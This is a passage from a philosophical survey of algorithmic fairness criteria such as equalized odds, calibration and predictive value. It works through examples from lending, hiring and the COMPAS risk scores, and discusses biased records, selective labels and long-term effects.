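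His main reason is that the false positive rate applies to people already known to have a negative outcome, who would not need a prediction. A sound estimate of someone's risk should use all the available information, including that the model flagged her. This leads to the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people whose true outcome is negative.

Hinsch considers an exception in which an airline passenger knows that he isn't carrying a bomb, but the security staff don't. If the screening flags 2% of harmless passengers, he estimates his risk of a false alarm at 2%. The staff must multiply that figure by the probability that he is harmless. When there are very few bombers, the two estimates are almost identical. If half the passengers were dangerous, the staff's estimate would be 1%. Hinsch denies that we must always act on what other people know about themselves. He adds that borrowers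 often don't know whether they will repay, and that a bank may predict it better than they can.

He is right that staff can't treat a passenger as harmless just because the passenger knows he is. But they can measure from past cases how often the screening flags harmless members of each group, and use those rates when they choose a procedure. So not knowing which passengers are harmless doesn't make equal error rates impossible. The disagreement is about whether staff owe harmless people equal odds of being flagged.

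A comparison with ordinary hiring counts against the critics. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a job market in which past sexism has left more men than women qualified. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and a test passes 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people of either sex. Then 48 of the 56 men who pass are qualified (86%), compared with 32 of the 44 women (73%). A pass is therefore stronger evidence that a man is qualified than that a woman is. Yet Lippert-Rasmussen, like many others, thinks fairness gives no reason to correct this, for instance by setting women a higher pass mark.

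He presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true: that a lack of calibration isn't unfair bias in hiring, that it is unfair bias in sentencing, and that hiring and sentencing don't differ in this respect. He is confident that we should judge algorithms by the standards we apply elsewhere, but less sure which claim to give up. He leans towards dropping calibration as a requirement in some cases where base rates differ. He doesn't endorse equal error rates instead, and suggests that perhaps neither defines fairness.

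The hiring test satisfies equalized odds but gives unequal predictive values, while Long's teacher gives Bs of equal predictive value but violates equalized odds. Both procedures seem fair, which suggests that people are responding to the fact that everyone takes the same test or is graded by the same rubric. If so, neither example is good evidence for a statistical criterion.

A more telling case would involve two equally reliable borrowers, one from each group, whose records differ through no fault of their own or the bank's. Better records are unobtainable, and the bank rejects one borrower because of the difference. Someone who thinks the rejected borrower has a complaint against the bank is comparing people by what is true of them, whereas someone who thinks she was merely unlucky is comparing them by the evidence. Castro describes a principle that fairness means satisfying people's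 claims in proportion to their strength, but it would settle the case only if we first decided whether a claim to a loan rests on being reliable or on being able to show it.

### Whether fairness governs predictions or decisions

The two sides also disagree about what can be unfair. Hedden is mainly concerned with predictions. One objection is that predictions about coins can't be unfair because nothing depends on them. He replies that this concedes his point about the algorithm, and that if unfairness appears only when people act, we should blame the decisions. He also points out that beliefs may wrong people on their own, as when someone assumes a black guest at a club is on the staff. One could also attach prizes and penalties to the coin predictions without making them unfair to either room.

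In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that equal predictive accuracy is ill-suited as a measure of fairness because it concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how we act. She holds that error rates bear on what to do with the scores, so people who treat the two measures as rival conceptions of fairness are comparing answers to different questions.

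The separation is hard to maintain when a score leads directly to a decision. In Long's example, the same score means an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for black defendants. Because the court has a false belief about the score, it detains black defendants at a lower level of risk than white defendants. Calibration matters to action here because the court acts on what it believes.

We can test the disagreement by keeping the predictions fixed and changing their use. A court could use the same risk scores to detain people or, as in Long's cash programme, to pay them. If we think the unequal error rates wrong black defendants when the court detains people but not when it pays them, our objection is to the decision and its consequences.

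Hedden thinks unfair results may call for changes outside the algorithm. He compares this to a congestion charge that weighs most heavily on poor drivers, where a city could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. The possible changes he lists include different risk thresholds for different groups. He could therefore support some of the decisions that defenders of equal error rates want while denying that the predictions were unfair.

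### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman thinks a gap in error rates could be evidence of unfairness without being unfair in itself. She looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which shows which kind of mistake a tool tends to make about a group. For COMPAS, dividing the false positive rate by the false negative rate gives about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. She thinks such a difference suggests that the data may be biased or that the tool may compound an earlier injustice.

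Her measure isn't the same as equalized odds. If one group has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, and another has rates of 20% and 40%, the ratios match even though the second group suffers twice the rate of each error. The ratio can also differ between groups when nobody has done anything wrong, as in Hedden's example, where it is 3 in Room A and 1 in Room B. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* acknowledges that the ratio can mislead.

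Hedden agrees that unequal error rates may provide some evidence of unfairness, and says the strength of that evidence depends on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains. Hinsch thinks unequal error rates indicate procedural unfairness only if predictive values differ too. By that standard, the gap in COMPAS's error rates would not indicate procedural unfairness, because its predictive values were similar for both races.

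But both statistics rely on records of rearrest, not reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest black people than others for the same conduct, the scores can overstate black defendants' risk even when predictive values are equal across groups, and the measured error rates will also be distorted. Long considers such miscalibration plausible, and thinks courts should correct it directly instead of equalizing false positive rates. An independent measure of offending would help more than either statistic to show whether the scores overstate black defendants' risk.

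Long also describes how a high false positive rate can do harm. When a court detains many harmless people from one community, the damage may grow faster than the number detained. Others may notice the rate and draw hostile conclusions about the group. Both effects would make each needless detention in that group worse and could justify a higher threshold for detaining its members.

Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate tool. She suggests letting the algorithm use race to determine which other facts are informative. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones. She argues that US law restricts this less than many developers assume.

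### Attempts to reconcile the criteria

Some philosophers have tried to avoid the choice by adjusting the criteria. In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) uses matching, a method from causal research that compares members of different groups who are otherwise alike. He argues that equalized odds and equal predictive value no longer conflict when modified in this way. His article *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, published the same year, has the same aim.

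The earlier example of a bank that knew everyone's exact chance of repaying shows how matching can help. Group A had 70 applicants with an 80% chance and 30 with a 20% chance, and Group B had the reverse. Matching applicants by their chance of repaying leaves 30 of each kind in each group. The TPR is then 80%, the FPR is 20% and the predictive value is 80% in both groups, so the original gaps came entirely from the mix of applicants.

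The result depends on what we match people by. If we matched applicants by postcode, a bank that refused everyone in one neighbourhood would pass, because it would treat matched applicants alike. Matching removes the mathematical conflict, but people who disagree about which differences are relevant will still disagree about which matches are fair.

Others have looked for something weaker than calibration that is compatible with equalized odds. One candidate, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed, is base rate tracking. It requires the gap between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group, so that scores differ between groups only as much as the groups do. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that this doesn't help. If f⁺ is the average score of people whose outcome is negative,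 f⁻ is the average shortfall from 1 among people whose outcome is positive, and μ is the base rate, then

average score − μ = f⁺ − μ(f⁺ + f⁻).

Equalized odds makes the false positive rate f⁺ and the false negative rate f⁻ the same in every group. The difference between the average prediction and the base rate can then match across groups only if the base rates are equal or if f⁺ and f⁻ are both zero (perfect prediction). In the original bank example, f⁺ is 0.1 and f⁻ is 0.2. The average prediction is 8 points below the base rate in Group A (52% against 60%) and 1 point above it in Group B (31% against 30%). Comparing ratios instead of differences leads to the same impossibility.

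Nielsen and Stewart propose a weaker condition called spanning, which requires a group's base rate to lie between its members' lowest and highest scores. If a quarter of a group would reoffend and every member scored above 25%, the scores would clearly exaggerate the group's risk. Spanning and equalized odds can both hold even when base rates differ and scores are imperfect. For example, both hold if one person in three is positive in one group and two in three are in another, and everyone who is positive scores 2/3 while everyone else scores 1/3.

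Much of this compatibility comes from how little spanning requires. A bank that gives only yes-or-no predictions satisfies spanning in any group where it accepts at least one person and rejects at least one, however badly it chooses. Nielsen and Stewart accept that spanning is weak and offer it only as one necessary condition among others. They answer the worry that it is too easy to satisfy by arguing that a bank that carelessly gave out scores of 0 and 1 would risk violating equalized odds. That reply works only for someone who already thinks unequal error rates are unfair.

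## What error rates cannot show about reasons and qualifications

Equalized odds does not depend on a bank's reasons for rejecting people, so a bank that rejects people for bad reasons can satisfy it. It also relies on recorded outcomes to determine who was qualified, so errors in the records can make a fair bank fail it.

### Two scenarios with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of group, true outcome and score (or decision). Equalized odds, statistical parity and calibration are all oblivious. Hardt and colleagues construct two scenarios to show what such tests miss.

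One case amounts to profiling. The bank knows a trait, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, that reveals her group but gives no further information about repayment. It also knows her financial record, which differs between the groups only because their repayment rates differ. The most accurate score combines the two, so applicants from the group that repays less often receive lower scores because of their group.

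In the other scenario, the bank knows her income. The groups have different incomes, but people with the same income are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. The most accurate score is therefore income.

Let the group A and the outcome Y each be 1 or −1, where Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and put half the applicants in each group. In the profiling scenario,

Pr(Y = y | A = a) = 1/(1 + exp(−2ay)), record = Y + noise, best score = A + record,

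where the noise follows a standard bell curve. In the income scenario, incomes in group a (on an arbitrary scale) follow a mixture of two bell curves. One has its centre at a + 1 and a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−2a)), and the other has its centre at a − 1 and the remaining weight. Then

Pr(Y = y | income = x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2xy)), best score = income.

The best scores in the two scenarios behave identically. In the profiling scenario, members of group a score a + 1 plus noise if they repay and a − 1 plus noise if they default, so their scores have exactly the same mixture distribution as incomes in the income scenario. By Bayes' rule, anyone with a score of r repays with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2r)), as in the income scenario. In both scenarios, subtracting A from the best score gives the best score that satisfies equalized odds.

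If the bank accepts everyone with a score above zero, the following figures hold in both scenarios.

| | High-repayment group (A = 1) | Low-repayment group (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 88% | 12% |
| Best score: TPR, FPR | 98%, 50% | 50%, 2% |
| Equalized-odds score: TPR, FPR | 84%, 16% | 84%, 16% |

With the best score, the bank rejects half of the people in the low-repayment group who would repay. Suppose one of them has a score of −0.5. In the profiling scenario, her record is 0.5, and the bank would have accepted the same record from a member of the other group. She can complain that the bank counted her group against her. In the income scenario, the bank would have rejected anyone with her income. She may object that income is poor evidence about her, or that her group earns less, but the bank did not treat her differently because of her group.

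The correction also means different things in the two scenarios. In the profiling scenario, the equalized-odds score uses only the financial record. In the income scenario, it adjusts income for group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". The bank then accepts a member of the low-repayment group with an income of −0.5 and a 27% chance of repaying, and rejects a member of the other group with an income of 0.5 and a 73% chance. If the rejected person would have repaid, she can complain that the bank counted her group against her. The example also illustrates Hardt and colleagues' defence of such adjustments, since group correlates more strongly with the best score (0.83) than with repayment (0.76).

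Someone who thinks fairness means treating people of equal risk alike might see no difference in fairness between the two scenarios. In both, the best score is calibrated and the chances are 27% and 73%. The example shows a limitation of statistical tests only if the reasons for a decision matter to its fairness. If they do, replacing equalized odds with calibration wouldn't help, because no oblivious test can distinguish the scenarios.

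More data would not be enough either. Hardt and colleagues point out that a single data set could contain the trait, the record and the income, with income equal to the sum of the other two, and still fit both accounts. An auditor has to know what the columns mean and which ones affect repayment.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes examining how a model reaches its predictions. His method calculates how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then trains a second model to predict people's groups from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the first treats the groups differently, even if their outcomes are the same. This could reveal a model that favours a group on one feature and penalizes it on another so that the effects cancel out. But the method would flag both scores in both scenarios, because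 financial records and incomes also differ between the groups. Someone reading the contributions could see whether the bank was using language or income, but would still have to judge which was acceptable.

### When records put people in the wrong category

Checking whether a tool satisfies equalized odds requires reliable records, but rearrest records miss people who reoffend without being caught. Suppose two groups each contain 100 defendants, 40 of whom reoffend. In each group, a tool rates 30 of the 40 reoffenders and 9 of the 60 others as high risk, so it satisfies equalized odds. The police catch half of the reoffenders in Group A and 90% in Group B, regardless of how the tool rated them.

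| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk, among people who did not reoffend | 9 of 60 (15%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Rated high risk, among people not rearrested | 24 of 80 (30%) | 12 of 64 (19%) |
| Rated high risk, among people rearrested | 15 of 20 (75%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |

The records list 20 reoffenders in Group A as harmless, and the tool correctly rated 15 of them high risk. An auditor who relies on rearrest will conclude that the tool is biased against Group A. One way to close the apparent gap is to rate about seven more people as high risk in Group B, which the police watch more closely. Nearly all of these additional people would be harmless, and they would be rated high risk because of the error in the records.

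*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how far such errors could change the conclusions about COMPAS. It cites surveys in which white people were at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing matter much less.

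They ask what would follow if white defendants had reoffended at the 51% rate recorded for black defendants, instead of the 39% recorded for white defendants. About 294 of the 1,488 white defendants with no rearrest would then be hidden reoffenders. For simplicity, they assume that nobody was wrongly arrested and that the records are complete for black defendants. They calculate a range of possible error rates because nobody knows how COMPAS rated the hidden reoffenders. Applying their formulas to ProPublica's counts gives these figures.

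| | FPR | Reoffenders rated low risk | High-risk ratings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 44.9% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| – if all hidden reoffenders were rated low risk | 29.2% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| – if rated high risk as often as rearrested white defendants | 16.3% | 47.7% | 77.2% |
| – if all were rated high risk | 4.6% | 36.6% | 93.6% |

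Both gaps in error rates remain in every case, and at least one is no smaller than in the records. This counts against the view that COMPAS's unequal error rates only reflect different rates of reoffending, since the groups reoffend equally often here. The last column also weakens the company's defence that high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both races. If COMPAS was as good at detecting hidden reoffenders as the others, a high-risk rating was correct for 77% of white defendants and 63% of black defendants.

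The 12-point correction is an assumption that Fogliato and colleagues use to test the conclusions, not an estimate of how much crime the police missed. But it shows that biased records can undermine calibration as well as equalized odds. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes COMPAS as biased as a measure of reoffending but not of rearrest, and attributes the problem to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. The claim that COMPAS is unbiased for rearrest holds only if calibration is the test, because its error rates were unequal for rearrest too.

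Medical records can have the same problem. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis. If a screening tool misses a sick patient whom doctors also missed, its answer matches the records and counts as correct.

Recent work on images shows how misleading such measurements can be, because it can compare corrupted labels with the originals. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) measured how well models' outlines of objects in pictures overlapped with the labelled outlines. On a set of face images, when the corruption increased from 50% to 75%, the gap between subgroups measured with the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. These are overlap scores, not true and false positive rates, but the danger is similar, since a developer who reduces the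 measured gap may increase the true one.

### Outcomes that the bank never sees

Even accurate records can be incomplete. For example, a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

If the bank calculates its TPR from borrowers alone, it always gets 100%, because everyone known to have repaid got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the measured gap in equal opportunity is then always zero, however many qualified people the bank rejected. The FPR is also always 100%, because everyone known to have defaulted got a loan too.

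The bank could use a model to guess what the rejected applicants would have done. If r is a group's rejection rate, ε is how much the model overestimates the repayment rate of its rejected members, and φ is the group's base rate after the guesses are filled in, then

measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − rε/φ).

Suppose the bank accepts 48 of the 60 qualified people in Group A but only 20 of the 30 in Group B. The true TPRs are 80% and 67%. If the model correctly labels all 12 of the qualified people rejected in Group A as people who would have repaid, but only 5 of the 10 in Group B, the measured TPRs are 48 of 60 and 20 of 25. Both are 80%, so the bank appears to satisfy equal opportunity because the model missed five qualified people whom the bank rejected in Group B.

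Valdrighi and colleagues reduce this error by giving more weight to past borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants, and by encouraging the bank to lend to a wider range of people. In partly simulated tests, their method was about as fair and effective as one given everyone's true outcome. However, if the bank has never lent to a certain kind of applicant, it has no past borrowers to compare them with. It must either risk lending to some of these applicants or accept that it can't measure how it treats them.

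### When group membership affects who is qualified

Even with complete and accurate records, error rates would not show how people became qualified. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, imagine a graduate school that requires a test held only on a minority group's religious holiday. Most members of the group can't take it, but a few do, and the test perfectly identifies who is qualified. Equalized odds holds among the people who took the test, even though the position isn't open to everyone.

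Suppose 50 of the 100 people in each group are capable of the course. Everyone in the majority takes the test, but only 10 members of the minority do, 5 of whom are capable. The school admits all the capable people who took the test and nobody else, so among test-takers the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. If we count everyone who might have applied, the school admits all 50 capable people in the majority but only 5 of the 50 in the minority.

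A defender of equalized odds could say that the larger count is the right one. But the school has no test results for the people it kept away, and if "qualified" means having passed the test, those people aren't qualified.

Castro and colleagues imagine that minority students do worse on a difficult test because they can't afford to prepare for it. If the test accurately measures who is ready for the course, these students are less ready. Equalized odds compares them only with equally unprepared members of the majority, so the comparison leaves out the cost of preparation.

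One alternative is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction had she belonged to another group. It can sometimes catch unfair influences on qualifications, but Castro and colleagues think it also gives wrong results. In one case, an internship requires fluent Spanish. Many Hispanic applicants speak Spanish at home, so some would have failed the language test had they not been Hispanic. The test therefore violates counterfactual fairness, even though every applicant had the chance to study Spanish at school. In another case, a school selects students who took a pre-law course that only one of two local high schools offers. Because the students were randomly assigned to these high schools, the rule can satisfy counterfactual fairness even though half of them never had the chance to take the course.

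*Machine learning fairness notions* gives a simpler example of a gap that equalized odds leaves in place. Of 20 men and 20 women who apply for jobs, 16 men and 2 women are qualified. An employer with 9 places hires 8 qualified men and 1 qualified woman. The TPR is 50% and the FPR is zero for both sexes. If the jobs pay well, the men can afford better education for their children, and the gap in qualifications may grow.

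Equalized odds doesn't create this gap, since an employer who hired every qualified person would also hire eight men for each woman. But it gives the employer no reason to reduce the gap. *Machine learning fairness notions* suggests that statistical parity would help to close such gaps over time, but acknowledges that it is controversial whether long-term effects should count against equalized odds. The immediate drawback of parity here is that if the employer hired five men and five women, at least three of the women would be unqualified. Whether hiring them narrowed the gap would depend on how they fared in the job.

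### Whether fairness criteria help over time

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study this kind of effect in lending. In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. If Δ(x) is the average change for borrowers who start with a score of x, the group's average score changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with that score and τ(x) is the share of those people who get loans. Everyone else's score stays the same.

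If the bank lends first to the people with the highest scores, each new loan initially raises the group's average score. Eventually, the bank reaches people so likely to default that further loans lower the average. A fairness criterion that makes the bank lend more can therefore help the group, or harm it if the bank ends up lending too much.

In the simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises her score on average if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only if that chance is above 80%. If her chance is 70%, a loan would raise her score by 7.5 points on average, but the bank would expect to lose money. Fairness criteria can do good by leading the bank to lend to people like her. But a loan to someone with a 50% chance would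 lower that person's score by 37.5 points on average.

Liu and colleagues assume, as in this example, that every loan the bank expects to profit from also helps the borrower on average. A bank that only maximizes profit then never lowers a group's average score. Statistical parity and equal opportunity can each raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. Both criteria can lead the bank to lend too much to the disadvantaged group when that group is small, because the bank would rather make bad loans to a few people in that group than give up profitable loans to the majority.

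Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the group it is meant to protect. This happens if a profit-maximizing bank lends to a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than of the advantaged group, but to a larger share of its qualified members. To equalize the true positive rates, the bank then lends less to the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues trace this to high inequality within that group.

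The simulation used the same credit scores as Hardt and colleagues, with a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, parity lowered black people's average score, and equal opportunity had about the same effect on their scores as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times what the bank earned on a repaid loan, neither criterion lowered their average score. The bank then needed a 91% chance of repayment to lend for profit, which left much more room to lend to people who would benefit.

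One theorem by Liu and colleagues is relevant to equalized odds, although they did not test the full criterion. For any given number of loans to a group, the group's average score improves most if the loans go to its highest-scoring people. Equalized odds often requires coin flips that give some loans to lower-scoring people instead, which in this model reduces both the benefit to the group and the bank's profit.

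The model covers only one round of lending and average scores, so it can't predict what would happen over a generation. For the hiring example, it mainly shows that equalized odds isn't worse than parity just because it keeps an existing gap, since parity might widen that gap. Liu and colleagues suggest targeting the result directly by choosing the loans that most improve the disadvantaged group's scores within a limit on lost profit. That requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers.

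Biased measurements make error rates less trustworthy, but they can also strengthen the case for intervention. If a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's scores, it lends too little to that group, and Liu and colleagues show that criteria that lead it to lend more are then more likely to help.

### How much the defenders concede

Defenders of equalized odds can reply that it was meant only for cases where outcomes are recorded reliably. Hardt and colleagues state this condition themselves, and Bargh and colleagues also reserve the criterion for cases in which the true outcome is available. Errors in rearrest records would then be a reason to find better records or use another test. Such errors also affect any other criterion that relies on outcomes, including calibration.

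This is a reasonable answer to the problem of biased records, but it considerably narrows the criterion's use. *Machine learning fairness notions* points out that whether a true outcome is available depends on what is being predicted. A college that predicts who will graduate with high grades can eventually check, but if it predicts whom its staff would admit, the record contains only their judgments. Yet when Hardt and colleagues introduce equal opportunity, the favourable outcomes they list include "admission to a college" and "receiving a promotion", which are decisions that people make about applicants. A model trained on past promotions could satisfy equalized odds by giving equal chances to the men and women whom biased managers had chosen to promote.

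Reliable outcomes don't distinguish the profiling scenario from the income scenario, where the outcomes are already correct. Defenders of equalized odds concede more on this point, since Hardt and colleagues present the two scenarios as a limitation of their own criterion.

It also doesn't address the students who can't afford to prepare for the test. In the case of the religious holiday, the college is responsible for part of the inequality that its error rates leave out, because it chooses the test and sets the date. That is true even if, as defenders could say, a college deciding whom to admit can't be expected to correct unequal schooling, and equalized odds applies only to the college's decision.
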